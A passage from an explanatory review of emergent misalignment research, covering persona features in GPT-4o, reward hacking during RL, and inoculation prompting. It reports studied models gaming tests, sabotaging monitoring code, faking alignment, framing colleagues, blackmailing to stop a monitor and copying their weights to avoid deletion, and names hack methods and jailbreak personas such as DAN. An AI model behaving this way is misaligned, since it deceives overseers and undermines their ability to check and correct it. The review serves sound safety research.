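The same OpenAI team looked for the change in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions picked from a very long list:

$$a \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } f_j = 0.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $f_j$ is how active it is. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer as the model processed pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after narrow training and ranked the features by how much their activity rose, averaged over nine misaligned models.

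A rise in a feature's activity might be only a side effect, so the researchers tested whether the features cause misalignment. They took 1,000 features near the top of the ranking and steered the original model with each one, which means adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models' activations reduced the misalignment.

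The most effective feature is most active on pretraining documents that contain toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature's activity separated the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones without error. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

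The steering results need careful interpretation because the team chose the ten features for their effect on misalignment. But this selection did not guarantee that so many of them would represent characters and tones of voice rather than, say, computer security or medical error. The team also ranked the features using only the narrow training data, without any of the prompts that reveal misalignment, and the toxic persona feature and three of the sarcastic ones still came in the top 100.

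Marks and colleagues point out that features a network keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones built in post-training, so researchers may be finding characters because their tools detect these more easily. This bias is especially relevant to OpenAI's autoencoder, which learned its list of features from pretraining text. If narrow training had also created something new, the autoencoder could easily have missed it.

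The results suggest that the model learns a mixture of several characters, in proportions that depend on the data, rather than a single evil trait. Raising the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while raising the sarcasm and satire feature did make it say false things. Each narrowly trained model had its own pattern of bad behaviour, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any one feature. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice made a feature for understatement more active.

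OpenAI's researchers also found references to characters in the written reasoning of o3-mini, a model that works through a problem in text before answering. After RL with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, the models sometimes wrote that they should adopt a "bad boy persona", or mentioned "AntiGPT" or "DAN", names familiar from jailbreaks. In the SFT experiments, a model instructed to give wrong answers wrote the training data, and some trace of those instructions could have passed through the text. The RL grader, which returns one number per answer, can convey far less information. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", probably because the network already represents it.

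Independent evidence supports the idea that these representations predate post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts directions for character traits from checkpoints saved during pretraining. Adding directions from early checkpoints to the post-trained model still changed its expression of the trait. This gives the prior $P(h)$ a rough physical basis, but it doesn't show that narrow training works by moving the model along these directions.

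If narrow training only selected a different character, the model should still be able to play all the others as well as before. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tests this by asking models to answer a questionnaire on moral values in the roles of 100 different people, ten times per question. The original GPT-4o chose an end of the six-point scale 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The answers also became less stable after training on insecure code, with the ten answers differing by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of role and question, compared with 2 for the secure-code model and none for the original.

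So training on insecure code seems to damage the model's ability to represent different characters, as well as changing which one the assistant plays. A general loss of ability probably doesn't explain this, since none of the four model families tested had a detectable drop on a broad test of knowledge. But much of the damage also occurred after training on secure code, and that part can't explain malice. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that fine-tuning produces coherent and lasting changes of character and leaves ability intact. Its experiments used training data conditioned on a character, so they show what happens when the data express a persona clearly, which insecure code may not do.

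### The cost of staying narrow

Another explanation concerns the weights directly and doesn't need characters. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed in 2026 that training reaches general misalignment much more easily than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to fit the training data, and stable if small disturbances to the weights don't spoil the fit.

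Efficiency can act as the prior in Bayes' rule. Suppose a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights has a prior log-probability of $-\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, where $\sigma$ sets the scale, so larger changes are less probable. If a broad change and a narrow change fit the bad data equally well, the smaller one is more probable. The narrow change might have to be larger because it must raise the probability of bad answers on one subject and also cancel that effect everywhere else.

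To force a narrow solution, a developer can add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{narrow}}(\theta) + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x')\,\Vert\,\pi_{0}(\cdot\mid x')\big)\big].$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad examples. The second measures how far the model's answers to unrelated prompts $x'$ have moved from those of the original model $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The larger $\lambda$ has to be to keep the model well behaved elsewhere, the more strongly the rest of training favours the broad solution. Ordinary SFT on insecure code has no second term. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the original paper, Evans (2025) proposed that the model becomes broadly misaligned because training rewards malicious behaviour in one area and nothing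 pushes the model to stay aligned in the others.

Training doesn't penalise changes in behaviour outside programming, which explains why that behaviour can change but not why it gets worse. The persona explanation offers a possible reason. If pretraining has already built a direction for nasty characters, a small change along it may fit the bad examples better than any other change of the same size. The efficiency results would therefore follow naturally if the persona explanation were true, but they would also follow from any other machinery the domains share. In Askin and colleagues' artificial language, an answer with no moral meaning spread from one domain to another without any character being involved.

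A model can still learn the narrow solution even if the broad one is easier, as Schreiber and Goldstein showed for insecure code by stopping training early. Evans told Qureshi that networks can generally learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours, so he introduced the persona argument by warning that "we don't have a full explanation of exactly why this happens."

### A new character, or a part to play?

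On a rival account, the model still does something like inference, but narrow training leaves the assistant's default character unchanged. The model learns instead that certain cues mean somebody wants a bad answer, and it plays the requested part when a prompt contains similar cues. The old behaviour and the new role compete, which would explain why the same question sometimes gets a good answer and sometimes a terrible one. The mentions of DAN fit this account quite well, because in that jailbreak a user asks the model to pretend it has no rules.

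Several of the findings people cite for one account support the other equally. OpenAI's researchers made their insecure-code model almost fully aligned again with 35 small training steps on secure code, and 35 steps on correct health advice worked nearly as well. This quick recovery suggests that the model could still behave well, which would be true whether its default character had changed or it had learned a role. Both accounts also explain why training on insecure code doesn't make a model broadly misaligned when the user has requested that code. If training changes the model's default character, the code is no longer evidence of malice, because a helpful character would also comply with the request. If the model learns a role, the request already explains the bad code, so the model need not infer a wider role.

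The accounts make different predictions about prompts unlike the training data. A malicious character should be malicious on any prompt, whereas a role should fade as the cues for it disappear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. For each prompt, they calculated how far its activations in the original model were from the average for the bad training prompts. After narrow training, the models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before the training, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07).

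For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed four of the models to be evil. On a larger set of prompts, the correlation averaged −0.75 for the versions trained on insecure code, while for the versions instructed to be evil it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 and averaged near zero. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. That seems right if the switch is meant to be complete. The results are weaker evidence against Evans's mixture, in which the context affects which persona appears, and in OLMo the evil instruction produced much the same correlation as the training did. The correlations were also calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer of the network gave the best result, so the distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well.

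Two of their other experiments are harder to square with a stable character. In one, they rewrote bad advice as code with the same content, such as a function that returns a foolish medical recommendation. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. If the model were learning a stable character from the bad advice, the format should make little difference, although a string inside a function may look more like a placeholder than like sincere advice. In the other, they added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, which should also have little effect on a stable character. Depending on the tokens, the average harm score varied by between 51 and 74 points on a scale of 100.

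Li and colleagues also found that different bad datasets can change a model in different directions. In OLMo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. In contrast, OpenAI's toxic persona feature was more active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o, including the one trained on code. The studies used different models and different methods for finding directions, so both may be correct, but the GPT-4o feature is not a universal mechanism.

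The dependence on distance fits the role account better than a fixed character. It also fits the plainer explanation that Li and colleagues prefer, in which training on some prompts changes the answers to similar prompts, and neither characters nor roles add much. A persona account that lets each prompt call up a different character predicts nearly the same behaviour as role inference, so the two differ mainly in vocabulary.

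A sharper test would keep the question the same and change only what the prompt implies about the answer people want. Researchers could ask a model trained on bad medical advice a medical question very close to its training data, with and without a note that the patient is real and needs accurate help. If the model had learned to play a role when the prompt seems to call for it, the note should restore its normal answer, and activity in the toxic persona feature should fall before it starts answering. If the assistant's default character had become malicious, the note should make little difference, or even make the answer more harmful, because it tells the model that a real person could be hurt. A second test would use questions far from medicine, with and without a strong hint that a villain's answer is welcome. Role inference predicts that the hint would greatly increase harmful answers,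 whereas a model that had become malicious in general should give many harmful answers even without it.

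## Does rewarding a shortcut in reinforcement learning produce wider misalignment?

In most of the experiments so far, the model imitated bad outputs that somebody else had written. Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but they could much more easily reward cheating by accident, since RL strengthens whatever behavior passes the tests and tests often have loopholes. Anthropic published an experiment on this problem in November 2025.

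The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. In another version, the model learned about the hacks through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains it on invented articles, research papers and blog posts before RL begins. The hacks were simple, such as exiting the program before any test runs or returning an object that counts as equal to whatever a test compares it with.

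The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but its behaviour also changed outside the coding tasks. CyberScoop reports that the model pretended to be aligned, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and disrupted monitoring. In the most realistic test, the researchers had it use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to work on the research project's own code. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that in 12% of cases the model tried to sabotage that code in ways that would make reward hacking and other misalignment harder to detect.

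Evans told Qureshi that when a user asked the model about its goals, it would write in its reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible and that people would not like this. It would then answer that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant.

Reward hacking seems to have been necessary for these changes. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) lists three measures that worked in Anthropic's experiment: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. If RL on programming tasks were enough to cause the misalignment, preventing the hacking would not have helped. Anthropic's model and training environments are private, so other researchers have had to build their own versions to test how general the result is.

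### Repeating the experiment with open models

The closest replication comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three known hacks. An answer earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 point for putting its reasoning in the right format. The researchers left out problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try, which made honest success rarer and the shortcut more valuable.

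In the prompted version, the instructions described the hacks and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them anyway. In the SDF version, the instructions didn't mention the hacks, and only the Olmo models learned to use them.

The researchers then ran Anthropic's six misalignment evaluations, with a stricter judge that no longer counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant that learns from emails that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human portfolio manager breaks the compliance rules, and it has the opportunity to invent a violation. In Monitor Disruption, the firm is about to switch on a system that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses for three of the worst prompted runs and for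 all four SDF runs that learned to hack.

| Run | Standard open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 7B, SDF, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
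| Olmo 7B, SDF, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, SDF, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, SDF, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Most of the misalignment comes from Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption. The averages imply that the two evaluations missing from the table contributed almost nothing in any of these runs. The model that framed a colleague in 65% of trials gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the standard questions.

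The misalignment may therefore spread less widely than the word "broad" suggests. Framing a colleague and cheating on a test both involve faking evidence to get a result that somebody has promised to reward. A model that has learned to do this with code might also do it with emails, without acquiring a general wish to harm people. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that narrowly trained models misbehave more on prompts closer to their training data.

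However, the low scores on open-ended questions may be due more to the models than to RL. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B on insecure code with SFT, its average misalignment score rose by only about 4 points, and its scores on the question-based evaluations again changed little. So hacking in RL caused roughly as much misalignment in this model as the original method for producing emergent misalignment.

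The comparison with controls, which received identical RL with the hacks disabled, is less clear. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control after SDF and RL, but Olmo 7B's control had also become slightly more misaligned, which makes the 12.8% harder to interpret. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the synthetic documents alone raised misalignment before RL began, which Anthropic had not found. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompted hints, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack but became less misaligned.

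This confirms part of Anthropic's result. In some open models, RL with a faulty grader leads to serious misconduct outside programming. But Anthropic found misalignment on all its evaluations, while the open models showed it on only a few, at rates that varied a lot from run to run.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions failed and the model could pass only by cheating. The system prompt again hinted at the hacks. Five GRPO runs of only 24 steps each had different random outcomes, and the researchers compared the runs that learned to hack with those that did not. Misalignment rose on most of their measures as hacking began, with no similar rise in runs that never learned to hack. The measures included Frame Colleague, Monitor Disruption and eight scores from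 Petri, a tool in which one model plays out long scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another.

The timing is good evidence, but runs in which the model discovers the hack might differ in other ways from runs in which it doesn't. The researchers therefore also trained models on a version of the environment with the loopholes removed, and these models scored lower than the ones that hacked.

In a repeat of the experiment, the models were first trained on roughly 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. The documents were meant to make the hacking less damaging, but all of these runs ended up more misaligned than any ordinary hacking run (0.37 to 0.55 on the combined score, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). Training on documents about hacking can therefore affect how far the misalignment spreads, which complicates any experiment that uses documents to teach the hacks.

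### Hacks that the model finds for itself

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a large and varied set of flawed programming environments and let the models discover the hacks without hints or documents. In one hack, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success, which got it past tests that the researchers had expected to be hard to evade. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first.

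Both models learned to cheat regularly, and they also cheated in some environments they had never seen. But their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment evaluations stayed near zero, except for Kimi's score on Monitor Disruption, a test it had sometimes failed before the training as well. Petri scores also hardly changed. The models were capable of becoming misaligned, since SFT on insecure code did produce emergent misalignment in both.

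Even the cheating did not generalise very far. In one test, the models could have searched the files for the reward function and exploited it. They rarely looked, but when they did, they exploited it. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of hacks and a mild tendency to use them, but not a strong general drive for reward. They also say the training may have been too weak, especially for Kimi, and nearly all of it involved software.

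A commenter on their post claims that several earlier attempts to produce misalignment this way also failed and that nobody published them. If so, the published experiments make this misalignment look more common than it is.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a comparison that isolates the grader's effect more cleanly. OpenAI trained two copies of a model in the o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. The copy trained with a weak grader, which missed changes to the tests, was trying to cheat about 80% of the time by the end. The copy trained with a strict grader almost never tried.

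Both copies scored 0% for broad misalignment, but the cheating copy, trained with the weak grader, did worse on more specific tests. It was more likely to state an answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find one, and more likely to remove safety checks when that would help it meet a target. During training, the first kind of deception became more common in the cheating copy and less common in the other. Since only the grader differed, the faulty grades must have caused the change. As in the Olmo runs, the misalignment appeared in situations where misconduct helps the model complete a task, and not in answers to questions about ruling the world.

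OpenAI researchers found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as ordinary RL went on. In a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, one of the researchers says they found no misaligned persona and no misaligned answers on two of Anthropic's evaluations. But successful hacks were very rare in that training, so this is a weak test of whether hacking causes misalignment.

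### Teaching harmless hacks by imitation

RL experiments can't easily separate cheating from everything else that changes as a model practises. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used SFT instead. Their dataset contains 1,073 short conversations in which a user asks for something, such as a poem or a simple function, and explains how they will grade it. The assistant then games the grading. For instance, if the user rewards short sentences, it writes short sentences at the expense of the task. GPT-4o generated the conversations for 35 kinds of task, and a GPT-4o judge removed any that contained harmful or dishonest content.

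The cheating generalised strongly. GPT-4.1 tried to hack a chess program in 94% of games, although the training contained no chess and each training conversation had only one turn. The trained models also preferred graders who knew less, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that returned the highest possible score.

GPT-4.1 also became misaligned in ways unrelated to grading. It talked about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to copy its own weights to avoid deletion. It generally gave misaligned answers less often than it did after training on insecure code or bad medical advice, but it tried to copy its weights more often. Not all of the smaller models showed this wider change.

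Training GPT-4.1 on the coding examples alone did not cause emergent misalignment. It emerged only when the model was trained on the full variety of tasks, including the bad poems. OpenAI got a compatible result when it trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on unit tests. The model scored 0% for broad misalignment, although it became more deceptive on the specific tests.

One possible reason is that cheating on a unit test is weak evidence about character. Programmers write special cases to get a test to pass, often for innocent reasons. Someone who games the grading of code, poems and emails looks more like a person who doesn't care about the work. This explanation would also fit Yudelson and Ivanov's result, since their hacks were varied but nearly all the tasks involved software. It fits Jose and Stastny's less well, because two hacks on 103 coding problems were enough to change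 Llama's behaviour in quite different scenarios.

### Rewarding answers because they are wrong

A faulty grader rewards bad code by mistake, but OpenAI's researchers also tested one that rewards bad answers by design. In the persona experiments described earlier, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* applied RL to o3-mini and to a version of it trained without safety data. The training used about 6,000 synthetic prompts in each of four areas: code, health, law and car maintenance. Another OpenAI model, o1, graded the answers. The researchers instructed it to give high scores to insecure code or inaccurate advice in some runs, and to do the reverse in others.

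Models rewarded for accurate answers never became misaligned, but most of those rewarded for bad answers did, increasingly so as training continued. They also became less coherent, so the reported results come from the last saved copy of each model that gave less than 5% incoherent answers. When the ordinary o3-mini was rewarded for wrong health advice, training collapsed and produced neither high rewards nor misalignment.

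The version without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. In the team's SFT experiments on GPT-4o, leaving out safety training had made little difference. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in RL because the model generates the outputs that are graded. If it rarely gives very malicious answers, the grader has few to reward.

This experiment is closer to training on bad advice than to reward hacking, because a reader could see what was wrong with the outputs that earned high scores. It is still useful because the model wrote those outputs itself, rather than learning from another model's text.

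### What a score can select

RL largely removes the worry, raised earlier about SFT, that a student picks up a bad character from traces of another model's instructions, because in RL the student writes the outputs itself and the grader only scores them.

Pass-or-fail grades give a model very little information. Jose and Stastny's 24 training steps used four problems each, or 96 in total. If the model wrote 16 answers to every problem (an assumed number), the grades would carry at most 1,536 bits, or 192 bytes. That is too little to specify broad misalignment from scratch, which supports the OpenAI team's inference that the network already represents it.

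GRPO can change behaviour quickly even with so little information. Suppose the model hacks the tests in 1% of its answers, and the tests are broken so that only hacks pass. A group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of containing at least one hack. If it contains exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26. These updates soon make hacks common. Once every answer in a group is a hack, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that group. Jose and Stastny observed a plateau like this in the runs that began with synthetic documents, where misalignment stopped rising once hacking had saturated.

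The updates also strengthen whatever tends to come with the hack. If the model writes "let's cheat" and then cheats, GRPO gives the same advantage to the remark as to the code. The updates could also strengthen something the text doesn't mention, such as a malicious character behind some of the answers. A model might give 99% of its answers as a helpful character that cheats 1% of the time, and the other 1% as a malicious character that cheats 30% of the time. About 23% of the hacks would then come from the malicious character, so rewarding hacks would strengthen it far out of proportion to how often it appears. If both characters cheated equally often, only 1% of the hacks would come from the malicious one, and rewarding them wouldn't favour it.

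This would explain some of the differences between the experiments. Yudelson and Ivanov's models found their first hacks easily, which suggests that cheating was already an ordinary coding trick for them and was weak evidence about their character. Yudelson and Ivanov report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find hacks without hints or documents. In the UK institute's prompted runs, the instructions forbade the hacks, so an obedient character should have used them less often than a disobedient one.

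Yudelson and Ivanov tested something similar by telling GPT-OSS that hacking was evil and forbidden. The model stopped hacking for a short time, then resumed, and its misalignment scores did not change. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because they added the warning after the model had learned to hack, and the model never mentioned it in its reasoning. By then, the warning may have had no effect on which answers contained hacks. A fairer test would include the warning from the first step and measure whether the earliest hacks come with more hostile reasoning than the honest answers do. Nobody has published such a measurement.

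In most of these experiments, the score is also not the only influence on the model, because hints and synthetic documents describe the hacks and sometimes how to regard them. OpenAI's comparison of weak and strict graders and Yudelson and Ivanov's training without hints come closest to isolating the score's effect. The OpenAI models changed in a few specific ways, while Yudelson and Ivanov's cheated more but otherwise hardly changed. A score can therefore produce misconduct that the grader never evaluated, but there is still little evidence that it can produce a broadly malicious model by itself.

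RL and imitation also affect each other, because developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes a small environment where a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks its answer. The paper found that models could learn to cheat even when only 1% of the SFT examples contained cheating. The cheating came back during later RL, which made it more common and spread it beyond the original task.

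A filter would have to be very accurate to prevent this. Suppose half of an old model's answers are hacks and a filter catches 98% of them. Out of every 100 answers, 50 honest ones and one hack remain, so hacks make up about 2% of the filtered data, twice the share that was enough in *Countdown-Code*.

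## Can the same outputs teach different dispositions?

A developer can filter bad outputs from the training data, or leave the outputs as they are and change the prompts that come before them. Several groups have tried changing the prompts, and the same outputs produced quite different models.

### Insecure code on request

The clearest early case is the control mentioned earlier, which kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the requests varied in wording and each gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples to teach secure programming. Models trained on this version gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

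A grader who read only the code would have to give this dataset the same marks as the original. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained this way on new programming tasks and found that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original dataset. The request therefore did not stop models from learning to write insecure code, but only the original dataset caused the broad change.

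### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Tan and colleagues turned the idea into a general method. Before SFT, the developer adds to the training prompts a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait or describes the model as having it. The answers and the rest of the training process stay the same. The developer then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

The simplest experiment used math problems with answers in all-capitals Spanish. GPT-4.1 trained on these answers learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals, although no training example contained all-capitals English. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, answered in all-capitals English 75% of the time when the test prompt included a request to be concise,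 and 35% of the time without that request.

They then tried the method on emergent misalignment, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They used three datasets: insecure code, the harmless reward hacks of Taylor and colleagues, and odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three. The models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without the instruction.

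Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently had the same idea, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They tried to suppress the very behaviour that the training answers displayed. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2-7B, a base model, on programming solutions that simply returned the value expected by the one visible test. The training prompts asked for code that would pass this test and fail on other inputs. They then gave the model ordinary prompts and checked its code with the visible test and two hidden ones.

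The model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions without the request. With two of the four instructions the researchers tried, it solved more problems than it had before training, although every solution in the training data was a hack. They think it learned from the hacks to write correct syntax and follow instructions. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much less well, so the difference between the training and test prompts doesn't explain the result by itself.

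The method also worked on three other tasks, though less consistently. In one, the model learned to give restaurant reviews a high score whenever they mentioned ambiance. In another, it learned to praise users and agree with their arithmetic, from training data in which the users were always right. In the third, it trained on rude but persuasive replies from an internet forum. In the arithmetic task, small changes to the wording of the instruction mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model much less likely to agree with wrong answers later, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction far less effective.

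Inoculation has some drawbacks. The developer has to know about the bad behaviour in advance to describe it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when a user asked it to. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

### Why a request changes the lesson

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. This follows from how SFT works, since the push on each target token is proportional to $1-p$. Suppose the model gives a token in the insecure code a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary prompt and 0.6 after an instruction to be malicious. The push then falls from 0.98 to 0.40. (These probabilities are invented.)

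Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. In the earlier table of characters, insecure code was strong evidence against the helpful character. But if the user asks for insecure code and both characters supply it 90% of the time, the code isn't evidence for either one. The helpful character stays 100 times as probable as the malicious one, however many examples the developer adds.

Several experiments support this explanation. For the insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared two instructions. One said that the model's code often contains a subtle error. The other, a placebo, kept much of the wording but said only that users often ask for code. Only the first prevented broad misalignment.

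They also tested whether an instruction could work through an association they had made up. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German after the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Next they trained it on German answers, each with the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When the German answers came with an ordinary prompt instead, the model spoke German even as Bob. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt did not keep German from spreading to other prompts. In a similar experiment with capital letters, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

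Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training. Instructions that brought it out more strongly generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, Qwen2-7B, none of the instructions made the model hack before training, yet they worked well as inoculation. The explanation could still hold, because an instruction can make a hack much more probable but still too rare to appear in a sample. However, developers can't always find a good instruction by watching how the model responds to it.

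A rival explanation is that the model fully learns the bad behaviour but ties it to the instruction, so the behaviour disappears only because the instruction is missing from the test. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small study by Joseph Bejjani in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment also brought it back most strongly.

This can't be the whole explanation either. The placebo was in every training prompt and missing from the tests, so the model could have tied its misalignment to the placebo just as easily. It did not, so the meaning of the instruction must matter. But if the instruction had left the model with nothing to learn, it would be hard to explain why Tan and colleagues could bring the misalignment back with "You write secure code", a prompt with no instruction to do anything bad. Both processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the instruction.

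### Permission to hack during RL

Both inoculation papers used only SFT. The main evidence on RL comes from Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, described in the previous section. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun to use the method when training Claude. The model saw the instruction both when it wrote its answers and when it was trained on them, but not when it was tested.

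The grader rewarded hacks in both cases, so the reward can't explain the difference. The earlier example of two characters suggests an explanation. The malicious character wrote only 1% of the answers but about 23% of the rewarded hacks, because it cheated far more often than the helpful one. If permission makes the helpful character cheat just as often, the malicious one writes only 1% of the hacks, and rewarding hacks no longer favours that character.

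This account also predicts that permission matters most while the model is writing. Anthropic tried adding the permission afterwards by rewriting finished transcripts and training on them with SFT. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this left the model misaligned, especially on tasks where it acted with tools. This fits the prediction because hacks written without permission may still carry signs of the character that wrote them. But the two versions also differ in training method, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the timing of the permission explains the result.

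### Honest answers that increase cheating

If adding an instruction can prevent a trait from spreading, removing one might help it spread. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tested this in 2025. Tan and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where removing an explanation increased reward hacking.

GPT-4o-mini was given short programming problems with the tests included in the prompt. One test in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing code that treated the wrong one as a special case. An extra instruction told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and warned that it would not get a reward otherwise. With this instruction, the model hacked in 28% of its answers.

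The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, chose honest ones, and used another language model to reject any remaining hacks. They checked many of the answers by hand and removed two or three hacks the other model had missed. This left 146 examples, each with written reasoning followed by an honest solution. They then deleted the instruction to pass the tests at any cost and trained GPT-4o-mini on the examples with SFT.

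On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts and used the same honest answers, the model hacked less often than before training. Every final solution in the training data was correct in both cases, and only the prompts differed.

Training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the instruction. That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because the instruction acts as a kind of inoculation against learning to hack from those examples. Training on hacks without the instruction produced the most hacking.

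The method works like inoculation in reverse. SFT teaches the model to write without the instruction what it previously wrote with it. For an answer $y$ to a problem $x$, the gap that training has to close is roughly

$$\log \pi(y\mid x, c) - \log \pi(y\mid x),$$

where $c$ is the deleted instruction. Most of the gap should come from text that the instruction made more likely, such as remarks about passing the tests. The honest code at the end was probably likely with or without the instruction, so it contributes little.

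The researchers found that 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. One problem had a test that wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get round the error, then wrote a correct function anyway. The researchers judged only two of ten randomly chosen traces to be as suspicious as their worst examples. They judged one borderline and seven innocent.

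### Does the reasoning explain the result?

The simplest explanation is that the model imitated the reasoning, including the remarks about tests, and that reasoning more about passing tests makes a model cheat more often. On this view, the labels were perfect only for the final code, and a careful reader of the whole output could have found part of what the model learned.

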